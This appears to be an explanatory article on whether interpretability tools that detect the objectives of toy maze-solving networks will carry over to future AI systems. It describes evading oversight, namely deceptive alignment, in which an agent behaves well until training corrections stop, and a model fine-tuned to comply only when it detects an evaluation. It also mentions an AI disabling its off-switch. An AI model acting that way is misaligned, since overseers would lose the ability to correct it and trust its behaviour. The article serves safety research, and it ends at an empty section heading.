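# Whether interpretability tools for detecting objectives will generalise from toy optimizers to future AI systems

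## What objective detection is and what it would take to generalise

Objective detection is the attempt to identify the outcome an AI system is pursuing by examining its internal computation, before the system achieves that outcome. It is part of interpretability, the study of how trained AI systems work internally. Researchers first tried it on toy optimizers, small trained systems that reach goals in simple environments, such as a simulated mouse that finds cheese in a maze, but the systems they worry about are large language models, the agents that companies build on them, and whatever succeeds them. Nobody yet knows whether a tool that finds a maze solver's goal could find a future AI system's goal, and the answer depends a good deal on what "the tool" means.

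Nearly all of these systems are neural networks. A neural network turns an input (a picture of a maze, a passage of text) into an output (a move, the next word) through a long series of simple arithmetic operations arranged in layers. Its weights are the numbers that stay fixed from one input to the next, and its activations are the numbers it computes along the way for a particular input. A training algorithm starts with random weights and adjusts them repeatedly until the outputs score well on a measure the developers have chosen. The developers can print out every weight and activation, and they know exactly what they trained for, but this information doesn't include a statement of what the finished network is aiming at, or whether it aims at anything.

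### Why behaviour may not reveal an objective

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. The trained network may be one too, in which case they call it a mesa-optimizer and the objective it uses in its search a mesa-objective. Training keeps a mesa-objective that happened to produce good scores, and no programmer specifies it. Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the measure that the developers trained on, and outer alignment is the separate problem of making that measure match what they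 want.

On this account, an objective is a fact about a system's internals. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it has no objective because it doesn't search for ways to do so. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish the mesa-objective, which is internal, from the behavioural objective, which an observer would infer from what the system does. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" produce the same moves in every training maze, so an observer couldn't tell from the training runs which one the agent would do in a maze with blue doors and red furniture.

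Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) deliberately produced this failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the experimenters moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. An agent that dies or gets stuck has failed in a more ordinary and arguably safer way, since a competent agent can do much more in pursuit of the wrong goal.

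Changes to training can reduce goal misgeneralisation. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels did so greatly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the problem in terms of proxy goals, which favour the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but different behaviour afterwards. It tests training methods that try to keep worst-case regret low, where regret is the gap between an agent's score in an environment and the best possible score there. In small grid worlds, these methods were more robust to proxy goals than the standard method of training for a high average score over random environments. But the CoinRun remedy worked because the experimenters knew to vary the coin's position, and neither result gives anyone a way to check a finished network.

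In CoinRun, testers can find the problem by moving the coin. Hubinger and colleagues also describe a hypothetical case, deceptive alignment, in which testing during training would find nothing. For example, an agent might move around a three-by-three grid with corners A and B. Training rewards it for reaching A, but its mesa-objective is to reach B in as many episodes as possible. The training algorithm corrects the agent only during the first two of five episodes. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, the correction makes A its objective from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. An agent that has worked this out does best by behaving perfectly until the corrections stop. To work this out, it needs an objective that spans episodes, some model of what training selects for, and an expectation that the threat of correction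 will end.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalises the general point. Each hypothesis about a system's objective determines a policy π(a | h, z), the probability of action a given the interaction so far, h, and any side information, z. A test produces only a finite set of interactions. If z carries information about whether a test is under way, a system can follow the good rule when z indicates a test and another rule when it doesn't. Its test results may then have exactly the same distribution as those of a system that always follows the good rule. The tester learns only that the correct hypothesis is one of those that would pass. To demonstrate this, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, so that it complied perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and diverged when the same intent was worded less explicitly.

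The theorem is close to true by construction, and it doesn't show how often training produces such a system unintentionally. It matters most when z reliably distinguishes tests from deployment. If z were noisy, the system would sometimes mistake a test for deployment and misbehave during it, so more testing would help. Santos-Grueiro accepts that behavioural tests find real failures and bound behaviour under the conditions tested.

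Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, note that experiments on behaviour alone can in principle identify an agent's goal if everything relevant is observable, the agent maximises its utility perfectly and continues to do so in every new environment, and the observer can design those environments at will. They think it unlikely that agents built on language models meet these conditions. They also note that an agent that keeps failing at a task may have the goal but lack the skill.

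### The tools for looking inside

Four tools are common in attempts to do better than watching behaviour. A probe is a small model trained to predict some fact from another network's activations. To build one for a maze-solving network, a researcher runs the network on thousands of mazes, records its activations and the cheese's location in each, and fits a simple model to predict the location from the activations. A good fit shows that the location is easy to read from the activations, but not that the network uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the standing weaknesses of probes.

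Activation patching directly tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. The researcher replaces some of the activations with ones saved from a run on a different input and observes how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists "resample ablation" among the method's other names. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, the researcher takes activations from the prompt "the capital of Italy is", inserts them into a run on "the capital of France is", and sees whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. Because the method only tests what differs between the two prompts, it misses what they share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

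Steering changes behaviour by editing or adding to activations, without retraining. If adding a pattern of activations reliably changes where an agent goes, then that pattern can affect the agent's choice of action. A probe alone can't establish this.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a few active features out of a very large set, in the hope that each feature stands for one concept. It is attractive because researchers don't have to guess beforehand which concepts to look for. But the reconstruction loses a good deal of information. Sharkey and colleagues report a test in which researchers ran GPT-4 on activations reconstructed by an autoencoder with 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

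None of these is yet an objective-detection tool, which would take a system's weights or activations and report what outcome the system is pursuing. They find locations, causes and concepts. To build such a tool, researchers would first have to define which of the many things inside a network counts as its objective.

### Detect, evaluate, intervene

Alignment researchers Paul Colognese and Arun Jose attempted this in 2023. Their work is based on a plan to detect a system's objective, evaluate whether the outcome it aims for would be good, and intervene before that outcome occurs if not. Colognese first considered the plan for an idealised overseer (whoever trains and monitors the system) that can detect every objective and judge every outcome correctly. Such an overseer can shut down any system that develops an objective with irreversible consequences. Losing the off-switch is one such consequence,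 so the overseer also keeps the ability to shut systems down.

Colognese doubted that these assumptions hold as stated. In practice, an overseer might find the objective in a form too alien to translate into an outcome. The translation might also omit important details, as when a predicted future full of happy people is really one full of people forced to look happy. Objectives may change while a system is in use, in which case one check before release would not be enough. A capable deceptive system might also make its objectives unreadable, so he argued that the overseer has to detect the objective to deceive before the system manages to hide it.

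Colognese and Jose define an agent's internal objective as the criterion its action-selection mechanism uses to select actions that lead to a particular outcome. The action-selection mechanism is whatever picks the agent's actions. They deliberately leave its form open, so it might search through possible plans, apply learned rules of thumb, or do some of both. In a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves, the internal objective is the function that scores positions. This definition is broader than that of the mesa-objective of Hubinger and colleagues, which exists only where there is a search.

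They use the definition to argue that there must be something to detect. An agent that reliably steers towards an outcome has to distinguish the actions that lead to it from those that don't. This requires information about the outcome, which the agent must contain and use before the outcome occurs. Colognese calls this internal target information. An AI trying to disable its own off-switch, for example, would need to use facts about where the switch is and how people guard it. An overseer could read such facts and act between the agent's first use of them and the outcome.

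The simplest case is a thermostat. Let T be the temperature of the room and S the temperature that the thermostat maintains. The rule is to turn on the heating if T is at or below S and the cooling if T is above S. Colognese wrote this rule as a tiny neural network with two intermediate units:

h₁ = max(0, S − T)

h₂ = max(0, T − S)

The network heats if h₁ is at least as large as h₂, and otherwise cools. With S at 20 degrees and the room at 17, h₁ is 3 and h₂ is 0, so the heating comes on. At 23 degrees the values swap and the cooling comes on. The network stores the target information, the number 20, as the constant term in each unit (20 in one, −20 in the other). It is there before the room reaches 20 degrees, and changing both constants to match a new setting will make the room settle at the new temperature.

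Even here, reading the target from the network's constants takes some care. Doubling every number that feeds into the two units and halving every number that leads out of them changes the constants to 40 and −40 but leaves the network's behaviour the same at every temperature. An overseer who had learned on the original network that the constant is the target would wrongly report that this one is heating the room to 40 degrees.

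A planning agent may have no single number from which an overseer could read its target. Colognese imagined a maze solver that simulates every possible plan, scores each outcome as minus the distance (horizontal plus vertical) between the mouse and a yellow star, and carries out the plan with the highest score. The target is implicit in the scoring function. To extract it, an overseer would have to find that function inside the network, recognise that its outputs are evaluations, and then search for the situation that scores highest, which is the mouse sitting on the star. Colognese thought finding and recognising the function would be the hardest part.

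Colognese and Jose tried out a first version of their ideas on networks that solve mazes, and they acknowledge the limits of their approach. Their definition implies that an objective contains target information and that the action-selection mechanism uses that information. But the mechanism also uses plenty of general knowledge about the world, and these two properties don't separate that knowledge from the objective. A method that only shows which things an objective concerns also doesn't distinguish "bring about X" from "prevent X", which hardly matters when X is reaching the cheese in a maze but matters a great deal when X is human flourishing.

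### What might carry over from a small system to a large one

"Will the tool generalise?" can be a question about a particular detector, the procedure for building detectors, or the definition of an objective, and the answers can differ even for a thermostat. Suppose a researcher has a detector for the original network that reads the constant in the first unit and reports it in degrees. It fails on the rescaled network, which does exactly the same job. The researcher could instead collect many small thermostat networks with known settings, record all their weights, and fit a model that predicts the setting. If the collection included rescaled networks, this procedure could produce a detector that works on them too. But the procedure requires examples with known settings, and it can't be applied to an old mechanical thermostat, which has no weights. The definition of an objective still applies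 to the mechanical one. To use it, the researcher would look for whatever part the device uses to separate "too cold" from "too hot", and check that moving this part changes the temperature at which the room settles.

For neural networks, the trained detector is the least likely to generalise. A probe fitted to a maze solver takes a fixed number of activations in a fixed order, and a language model's activations differ in both number and meaning. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) shows that the problem arises even between similar models. Language models contain many attention heads, components that draw information from earlier words, and a given head need not do the same job in two models, even if the models share a design and training data. Trott looked for heads that attend to the preceding token (a word or piece of one) in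 language models of four sizes, each trained from nine different random starting points. Such attention emerged at much the same stage of training in all of them, after roughly a thousand steps, but its position in the network varied considerably more. A description of what the heads do therefore carried over between models better than a record of where they are. However, attending to the previous token is about as simple a job as a language model has, and an objective may be much more complicated.

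Johannes Mayer, another alignment researcher, offers a comparison that explains why the definition might transfer when a detector can't. A programmer can step through a sorting program line by line on short lists until it is clear why it works, and can then be confident that it will sort a list far too long to check by eye. Mayer contrasts this with only running the program on some short lists and seeing that they all come out sorted. A trained detector is more like those test results, which don't cover the long list. Knowing what an objective is and how action selection uses it would be more like knowing why the sort works, which doesn't depend on the length of the list.

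The comparison assumes a lot. Mayer had in mind systems whose workings are transparent by design, and thought the argument would extend to neural networks if interpretability tools became very good. Also, the same program processes the short list and the long one, whereas a language model differs from a maze solver in more than the length of its input. Understanding transfers only if some structure stays the same, so the definition has to pick out a structure that maze solvers and future systems share. Someone still has to turn that definition into a working detection procedure for each new kind of system.

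Sharkey and colleagues point out that this sort of transfer has worked in biology, where decades of research on fruit flies and mice have produced insights and tools that researchers then apply to other species. They also warn that a field that studies only small toy models risks rewarding methods that fail in the settings that matter for safety. One safeguard is to test the tools on larger systems whose objectives somebody already knows, for instance in an auditing game, where one team prepares the systems and another tries to identify their objectives.

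The argument that work on toy optimizers will help with future AI systems therefore rests on four premises, and it needs all of them:

1. A system that reliably reaches goals holds target information, because it could not choose its actions without it.
2. In large systems this information takes a form that the same procedure, or at least the same definition, can find.
3. Researchers can check whether a tool works on systems whose objectives they already know, and those systems represent the ones that worry them.
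4. There is enough time to make the check on a new system before anyone deploys it.

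## How a goal was found inside a maze-solving network

Two early studies that looked for an objective inside a maze solver used networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained alongside the CoinRun agent. The maze game comes from Procgen, a suite of simple video games that generates new levels automatically. A mouse starts in the bottom-left corner of a maze and has to find a piece of cheese, which the original game places at random. Langosco and colleagues put the cheese in the top-right corner of every training maze. When they later put it elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the top-right corner.

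They also trained mice with the cheese placed at random inside a square region in that corner, using a larger region for each successive mouse. The larger the region, the better the mouse did when the cheese could be anywhere, but the mice kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. One mouse was trained with a region of 5 by 5 squares, in mazes of up to 25 by 25. When the cheese is elsewhere, this mouse sometimes finds it and sometimes goes to the corner instead. It is a good subject for objective detection because it moves competently towards either place, and it learned to head for the corner through ordinary training that rewarded it for reaching the cheese.

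### Which goal wins

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) analysed the internals of this mouse's network. The network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, which slide small pattern detectors across a picture to produce something like a map of where each pattern occurs. It takes a 64-by-64-pixel picture of the whole maze and outputs a probability for each of five actions (the four directions and staying put). It had been trained on 100,000 mazes over 200 million moves.

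Mini and colleagues began with the mouse's behaviour. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route from the start to the cheese and one to the corner. In many mazes the two routes share a stretch and then split at what they call the decision square. They collected about 5,000 mazes with such a square and tested whether simple facts about the maze could predict the mouse's choice.

The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A logistic regression, a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, was right 82.4% of the time. It used only three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese as each distance increased. Most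 of the improvement came from the distance between the cheese and the corner. Removing it lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the others lowered it by less than a percentage point.

The mouse can't walk through walls, so it is strange that it responds to the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. An agent that simply maximised its reward would respond to the number of steps. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby makes the mouse pursue it. This is one of their less reliable findings. When they ran the same regression on 13 mice with different training regions, the weight on this distance was zero for three and had the opposite sign for one.

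The broader conclusion, that the mouse pursues different goals in different mazes, is better supported. This complicates using a detector to name a system's objective, because the answer "it wants the cheese" would predict the wrong outcome in more than a quarter of these mazes. A useful answer would also need to give the conditions under which the mouse pursues each goal, and the three distances still leave about one choice in six unexplained. In some mazes the mouse settles somewhere other than the cheese or the corner.

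### Eleven channels that track the cheese

A network's predictions of future reward can be a misleading guide to its goal. The training method used for these agents produces both a choice of action and a prediction of future reward. Langosco and colleagues tested the two in CoinRun by making the wall at the end of the level permeable. The predicted reward was highest when the agent stood at the wall, but the agent went straight through in all 114 trials where it got that far. It didn't stop because the part of the system that chose actions had learned to go right, and only the part that predicted reward had learned to get to the wall.

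Mini and colleagues looked at activations about halfway through the maze network. The network has 128 channels at that point, each a 16-by-16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. Each cell in a grid corresponds roughly to a place in the maze. By moving the cheese and inspecting the grids by eye, they found 11 channels in which the pattern moved with the cheese. In channel 55, for example, the positive activations are where the cheese is.

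To test whether the network uses these patterns, the researchers replaced the values in the 11 channels with values saved from a run on another maze. If the channels matter only because they carry the cheese's location, values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the mouse's behaviour, however different the walls are. Values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the mouse behave as if the cheese were in that other place.

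Across 200 mazes, patching changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese locations differed, and in 11% when they matched. The gap is good evidence that the network uses the cheese's location. The 11% means the channels also carry something else that affects behaviour. The 40% is hard to judge by itself, because moving the real cheese wouldn't change the mouse's choice in every maze either.

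A second version of the test gave a weaker result. Here Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square in 30 mazes, and compared the 11 channels with 11 others picked at random:

| Channels patched | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 that track the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels show an effect of cheese location, as they should. But replacing their values with those from a maze where the cheese is in the same place changed the mouse's behaviour more than patching random channels did. If the channels encoded only the cheese's location, this replacement should have had no effect. Mini and colleagues suggest that they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on behaviour generally. They also point out that the same average over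 all squares could come from many trivial changes or from a few at the squares where the mouse's choice matters.

### Moving the goal by hand

If the network reads the cheese's location from these channels, writing a false location into them should send the mouse to the wrong place. Mini and colleagues tested this by setting one cell of channel 55 to +5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze, and leaving the other 32,767 activations at that layer unchanged. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This didn't always work, but the mouse doesn't always go to real cheese either. It was harder to send the mouse to squares far from the route to the top-right corner.

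To measure this they scored how strongly the mouse tends towards a given square. If the direct path to the square takes t steps and the mouse takes the right action at each step with probabilities p₁ to pₜ, the score is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

which is the geometric mean of the probabilities. Taking the root stops distant squares from scoring badly just because they are distant. They removed the cheese from the mazes, targeted each square in turn, and averaged the scores. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, editing channel 55 alone gave 0.647. Editing all 11 channels, with a smaller value of +1.0 in each, gave 0.695.

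The score is per step, so a small gain compounds over a path. If every step on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk straight to the target about 1.3% of the time. At 0.695 it would do so about 2.6% of the time, so neither edit gives reliable control over the mouse.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues infer that the network contains other, undiscovered circuits (groups of connected parts that do a job together) that respond to cheese. The reasoning is that real cheese affects every route by which cheese can influence the mouse, whereas the edit affects only the routes through the 11 channels. If there were no other routes, the two should work about equally well. Some of the gap could instead arise because one large number in an otherwise unchanged grid is a crude imitation of what the network computes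 when cheese is present. But they had tuned the size of the edits for the strongest effect, and editing more channels helped more than making a larger edit to one.

This hardly matters in a maze, but it matters a lot for oversight. An overseer who had found the 11 channels and shown that they steer the mouse might reasonably think they had found the whole mechanism, yet a system could lose those channels and go on seeking cheese through the rest. The experimenters know that something is missing only because they could move the cheese and compare the effect with that of their edits. Nobody can make that comparison for an objective they don't already know about.

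Mini and colleagues also ran the network on the same maze with and without the cheese, and took the difference between the two sets of activations at the halfway layer. In a test of 100 mazes, subtracting this "cheese vector" from the network's activations as the mouse moved made it much less likely to choose the cheese. Adding the vector had no effect. In many mazes, but not all, subtracting it had the same result as removing the cheese from the picture. The vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position.

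The results fit better with a vector that represents "there is cheese here" than with one that represents how much the mouse wants cheese. If the vector represented wanting, adding it should have made the mouse pursue cheese more strongly, and it should have worked wherever the cheese was. The presence of cheese at a location is still target information in Colognese's sense, since the mouse needs it to reach the cheese. But it is closer to a belief about the world than to a preference, and the part of the network that turns "cheese here" into "go there" remained unidentified.

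They made a similar vector for the corner by altering a maze so that its reachable top-right point was higher up and taking the difference in activations. Adding this vector drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it didn't deter the mouse. Oddly, the reverse held for the cheese vector, which could weaken the cheese's pull but not strengthen it. Researchers later used the same technique of adding activation differences on language models.

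This result supports the first premise, that a system which reaches goals holds information about its target. The second premise, that the same procedure can find this information elsewhere, already has a problem among small agents. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a later study that builds on this one, found no channels that specialise in particular targets in an agent with several things to collect. The agent picks its target through spatial gating, in which strongly negative activations mark the regions of interest and become much more positive as the agent collects what is there. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same layers learned the same encoding, so the study had not simply overlooked specialised channels. Someone who had learned from Mini and colleagues to look for a channel with positive activations on the target would have found nothing, even though adding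 the same value across a channel was enough to redirect this agent completely.

### Looking for the objective in the weights

Mini and colleagues knew that the mouse had been rewarded for cheese, and they recognised the cheese channels on sight. An overseer would want a procedure that relies less on already knowing the objective. Before his work with Colognese, Jose tried to develop one in *Trying to isolate objectives* by comparing a network's weights before and after its objective changed.

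He planned to train a small agent for a long time on one reward, A, until it had learned its environment well, and then to train it further on a different reward, B, in the same environment. He reasoned that the second round of training would mainly change the agent's objective, because the agent would already have learned how the environment worked. Comparing the weights from before and after that round would then show where the network stores its objective.

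This assumes that the agent works out what to do afresh each time, from its knowledge and its objective. If the training has also stored habits of action in the weights, these change as well, and the difference mixes them with any change in the objective. Jose tried to get around this by running the change backwards. If M_A and M_B are the weights after each stage, he computed

M* = M_A − (M_B − M_A)

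and expected an agent with these weights to lean towards making reward B as small as possible. The subtraction would also damage the agent's general competence, so he planned to retrain it briefly on reward A and see whether the lean showed up. It didn't.

Jose concluded that he had assumed a linear relation between weights and objectives, so that the opposite change in weights would give the opposite objective. The thermostat network from the previous section shows why this needn't hold. Suppose further training moves its setting from 20 degrees to 22. Applying the opposite change to the original network gives a thermostat set to 18, not one that avoids 22.

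He also describes other problems with the work. He started experimenting before working out what he was looking for, because he assumed it would be simple. He realised too late that he should have chosen two rewards with as little in common as possible. He rushed the implementation to get quick results, and he plotted many graphs from which he learned little. Other changes could also have swamped the signal, such as the network attending to different parts of the environment or learning a new way to solve the task.

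Jose still thought a better version might work. One could train many copies of the agent on different second rewards and average the changes, hoping the incidental ones cancel out. But he came to doubt that there was always a single objective to find. An agent's objective might be a pointer to something in its environment rather than a description stored inside it, and a small agent might have only a collection of habits that different situations trigger. The mouse's behavior looks much like such a collection of habits, since it goes for the cheese when the cheese is near and for the corner when it isn't.

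### Probing for the target

The later paper, *High-level interpretability* (Colognese and Jose, 2023), starts with the definition that the earlier attempt lacked. Colognese and Jose predicted that a mouse that heads for cheese must hold the cheese's location in the part of the network that chooses actions, and that it has no reason to hold the locations of irrelevant objects there. They tested this on three networks with the same design, two of which Langosco and colleagues had trained. The first was trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right 15 by 15 squares, and it finds cheese fairly consistently. The second was trained with the cheese always in the corner square, and it goes to the corner. The third was untrained, with random weights. Mini and colleagues studied a different network, the 5-by-5 mouse.

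Colognese and Jose fitted probes at many layers of each network, typically on 1,500 maze images. One type takes all the activations in a layer and predicts an object's coordinates. The other takes the activations at one position in the layer's grid and predicts whether the object is there, so each maze supplies hundreds of small examples. The baseline score for this second type is 0.5.

In the first experiment, they probed each network for the cheese's location. As they had predicted, it was easier to read from the middle and later layers of the cheese-trained network than from those of the other two. The random network also beat the baseline. Convolutional layers roughly preserve the layout of a picture even without training, and this network design has shortcut connections that carry earlier activations forward. A probe score well above chance is therefore not evidence of an objective,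 and only the comparison between networks is informative.

The second experiment added a red gem to the maze and probed the cheese-trained network for the positions of the cheese, the gem and the mouse. The middle and later layers tracked the cheese and the mouse but not the gem. This is unlikely to be because the gem is harder to see. The probes did find the gem harder than the cheese to locate in the input, but they found the mouse harder still, and the later layers tracked the mouse easily. The cheese-trained network also kept about as much information about the gem as the random network did, which suggests that training had not led it to use information about gems.

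They then turned this into a demonstration of objective detection. The overseer knows the mouse might be after either the cheese or the gem, and wants to find out which before it gets there. The mouse takes a single action in a maze, the overseer records the picture and the activations, and everything resets. After 1,500 rounds, the overseer fits probes for both objects and compares their scores in the middle and later layers. If the gem scores higher, the overseer shuts the mouse down. In the demonstration, the cheese scored higher, so the overseer let the mouse run, and it went for the cheese.

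This is a very weak test. The probe results came from the second experiment, and the network was already known to seek cheese. A proper test would include a mouse trained to reach gems, to see whether the method flags it, but the researchers had no such mouse. They say they don't expect the method to detect objectives robustly in future systems. The experiment does show the full sequence from activations to a decision, carried out before the mouse reached anything.

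They also report that the method "somewhat works" when a yellow star replaces the red gem. The star's colour may be part of the difficulty. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a mouse trained to reach a yellow diagonal line chose a yellow gem over a red diagonal line 89% of the time. If maze networks tend to recognise their targets by colour, a network trained to find yellow cheese might well track other yellow objects to some extent.

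### What a probe score measures

Colognese and Jose originally described their probes as measuring mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A reader pointed out that this can't be right. Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be in any of 256 squares. Finding out which one takes 8 bits of information, and the picture of the maze supplies all 8. The network computes its activations from the picture, and no computation can add information about the cheese that the picture didn't contain. If X is the cheese's location, then

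I(X; activations) ≤ I(X; picture)

where I stands for mutual information. This is the data processing inequality, and it means that the raw picture always does at least as well as any layer of the network.

A probe measures something closer to usable information, which is how easily a particular kind of model can extract the answer. Usable information can increase from one layer to the next because a layer can rearrange the information in the picture into a form from which the answer is easier to extract. Colognese and Jose accepted the correction and added it to their post.

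The experimental results stand, but part of the theory behind them doesn't. The theory was that one could detect an objective by searching a system for things that have high mutual information with the target and that the system uses to select actions. High mutual information is too weak a test, because a photograph of the maze passes it perfectly and has no objective. If the test is instead how easily a particular probe can read the target, the result also depends on the choice of probe. A low score might then mean that the network doesn't use the gem's location, or that it stores the location in a form the probe can't read. Comparison with the random network helps to distinguish these explanations in the maze, but it would help much less with a system that had learned complicated representations.

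### What the method could not do even in a maze

Editing the network's activations can distinguish "reach the cheese" from "avoid the cheese", which probe scores can't do. When Mini and colleagues wrote a false cheese location into channel 55, the mouse went towards it, whereas a cheese-avoider would presumably have gone the other way. But this test requires watching what the system does after the edit, which is acceptable for a mouse in a simulated maze but less so for a system whose first wrong move could be serious.

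The method also fails on the goal that first made these mice interesting, which was reaching the top-right corner. Colognese and Jose probed for the corner's location and found that all three networks kept track of it, including the one with random weights, so the score can't show which of them is heading there. If the overseer applied the cheese-or-gem test to the corner-seeking mouse, the correct result would be that neither object matters much to it, but a rule that picks the higher score would still name one. The overseer would therefore miss goal misgeneralisation, which is what an overseer would most want to catch.

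Mini and colleagues found a way to strengthen the network's tendency to head for the corner, but only because they already suspected that the corner was a goal and built a pair of mazes to bring it out. Colognese and Jose likewise assume that the overseer has a list of possible targets and can label where each one is in every picture. For a future AI system, the list could be enormous, and the system's concepts might not match any that people would think to include. Colognese and Jose noticed that scoring channels one at a time could automate the search that Mini and colleagues did by eye. An overseer could then patch the channels that scored best to check whether the network uses them. This would be an improvement, but someone would still have to suggest cheese as a possible target.

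Even with a complete list, the scores wouldn't distinguish the objective from the other information the mouse uses to choose its moves. The mouse's own location was also easy to read from the later layers, and people can rule it out as the objective because they understand mazes. Colognese and Jose had hoped to narrow the search by finding the action-selection mechanism and examining only the information it uses, but they had no method for finding it. They assumed it was somewhere in the middle or later layers, since the early ones were probably processing visual input.

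## Whether small networks contain a search for a goal

The part of a network that selects actions may search, follow heuristics or do some of both. The objective can be in a different place in each case, which affects how hard it is to find.

An internal search generates candidate actions or plans, predicts the result of each, and scores the results. The system then takes the candidate with the highest score. If s is the current situation, f(s, a) is the predicted result of doing a, and U is the scoring function, the system chooses

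a* = argmaxₐ U(f(s, a))

where "argmax" means the a that makes the score as large as possible. Heuristics are learned rules that lead straight from a situation to an action, such as "if there is cheese close by on the right, turn right". At a fork in a maze, a mouse with a search would work out where each branch leads and compare the two destinations. A mouse with heuristics would respond to how the fork looks.

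In a search, the function U specifies the objective, so replacing U would change what the system aims for without changing f, its knowledge of the world. A system of heuristics may have no single part that specifies its objective. Each rule serves the objective only because training happened to reward it, so changing the goal from cheese to gems could mean rewriting every rule. The thermostat, which *High-level interpretability* classes as a heuristic system, is an exception because its setting is a constant. But a thermostat only controls temperature, and there is no obvious reason to expect a network with thousands of rules to store their shared objective in one place.

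### Retargeting the search

In 2022 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposed "retarget the search", a way to align AI systems that would work only if they contain a search. Developers would use interpretability tools to find the search inside a trained AI, find the AI's own concept of what people want it to pursue, and rewire the search to aim at that concept. They wouldn't have to write down human values or instil them exactly through training, because the AI would already have the concept and the ability to search for ways to achieve a goal.

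The proposal assumes that advanced systems contain a general-purpose search that works on any target it receives as input. It also assumes that the AI has a concept close enough to the one people have in mind.

Critics doubted that efficient systems would have a general-purpose search. They argued that an optimizer that does well with limited computing power gets its speed from heuristics that suit one objective. Stockfish, a strong chess program, runs a search that could in principle be used for any goal, but its shortcuts for judging moves only help with winning. If its goal were changed to having as many pawns as possible, those shortcuts would favour the wrong moves and its table of solved endgames would be useless. Defenders replied that the most dangerous systems will be general ones, which can't depend on tricks for a single task. They added that finding a search and reading its target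 would be valuable even if nobody could change the target efficiently, since developers who found the wrong target could retrain the system. This second reply matters more for detecting objectives, which only requires reading the target.

When Mini and colleagues wrote a false location into one of the cheese channels, the mouse often went there. This looks like a small case of retargeting, but a false location would mislead a mouse that just turns towards nearby cheese as well as one that plans its route, so the result isn't evidence of a search.

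### Maze solvers may be too small

In a comment on *Trying to isolate objectives*, a reader argued that most toy models trained by trial and error probably have no explicit objective. The commenter wrote that an explicit objective is useful to a system that already has some kind of internal search, and that simple heuristics should be enough until then, especially in small-scale training. If so, Jose was looking for something that wasn't there, and researchers would learn little about systems that do search from success or failure on a maze solver.

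Jose replied that this was plausible, but he had no strong view because trial-and-error training might produce a search even in a toy model. He thought working on slightly larger models would reduce the problem. A later comment made the disagreement easier to test by arguing that anyone who believes such training produces searching optimizers at scale should expect, with reasonable probability, to find a search and a roughly single objective in a network that solves random mazes.

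Another suggestion in the thread was to train on tasks that can't be done well without search, such as chess or Go, and to vary the rules so that the objective varies too. Jose worried that a small network might still use complicated heuristics if they worked about as well as the weak search it could otherwise perform.

Jose also hoped that the problem would go away in the systems that matter, since an AI capable of long-term deception might need an explicit objective to plan with. A commenter answered that people are general and powerful without any obvious single source of motivation. Someone reading a person's mind might find the neurons for "get a banana", but getting the banana is one step in a larger process, and the person might well work around any tampering with those neurons. Jose said he was looking for whatever drives the whole chain of planning. That is a stricter standard than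 most experiments on small networks have tried to meet, because they usually find a step or a route.

One maze network solves its mazes without searching in the sense defined above. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, told the podcaster Daniel Filan in an interview that his team had trained a recurrent network, which repeats the same computation many times, and found that it used dead-end filling. This method starts from a picture of the maze with black walls and white passages. A white square with black on three sides is a dead end, so the method turns it black. This can make the next square back a dead end, which turns black too, and so on until only the route from the agent to the goal is white.

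Dead-end filling doesn't compare plans or score outcomes. It uses the goal's location only to keep that square open. An overseer could find target information in this network, since the network must represent the goal's location, but there would be no U. The method also fails in mazes with loops, because squares on a loop never become dead ends.

Garriga-Alonso told Filan that he thinks mazes put little pressure on a network to plan. Only the agent's position changes, so a network with one activation per square can represent every possible state at once. An agent that takes a wrong turn can walk back, and in the cheese mazes, going up and to the right is often good enough. His team therefore moved to a game in which mistakes can be permanent.

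### A plan inside a Sokoban player

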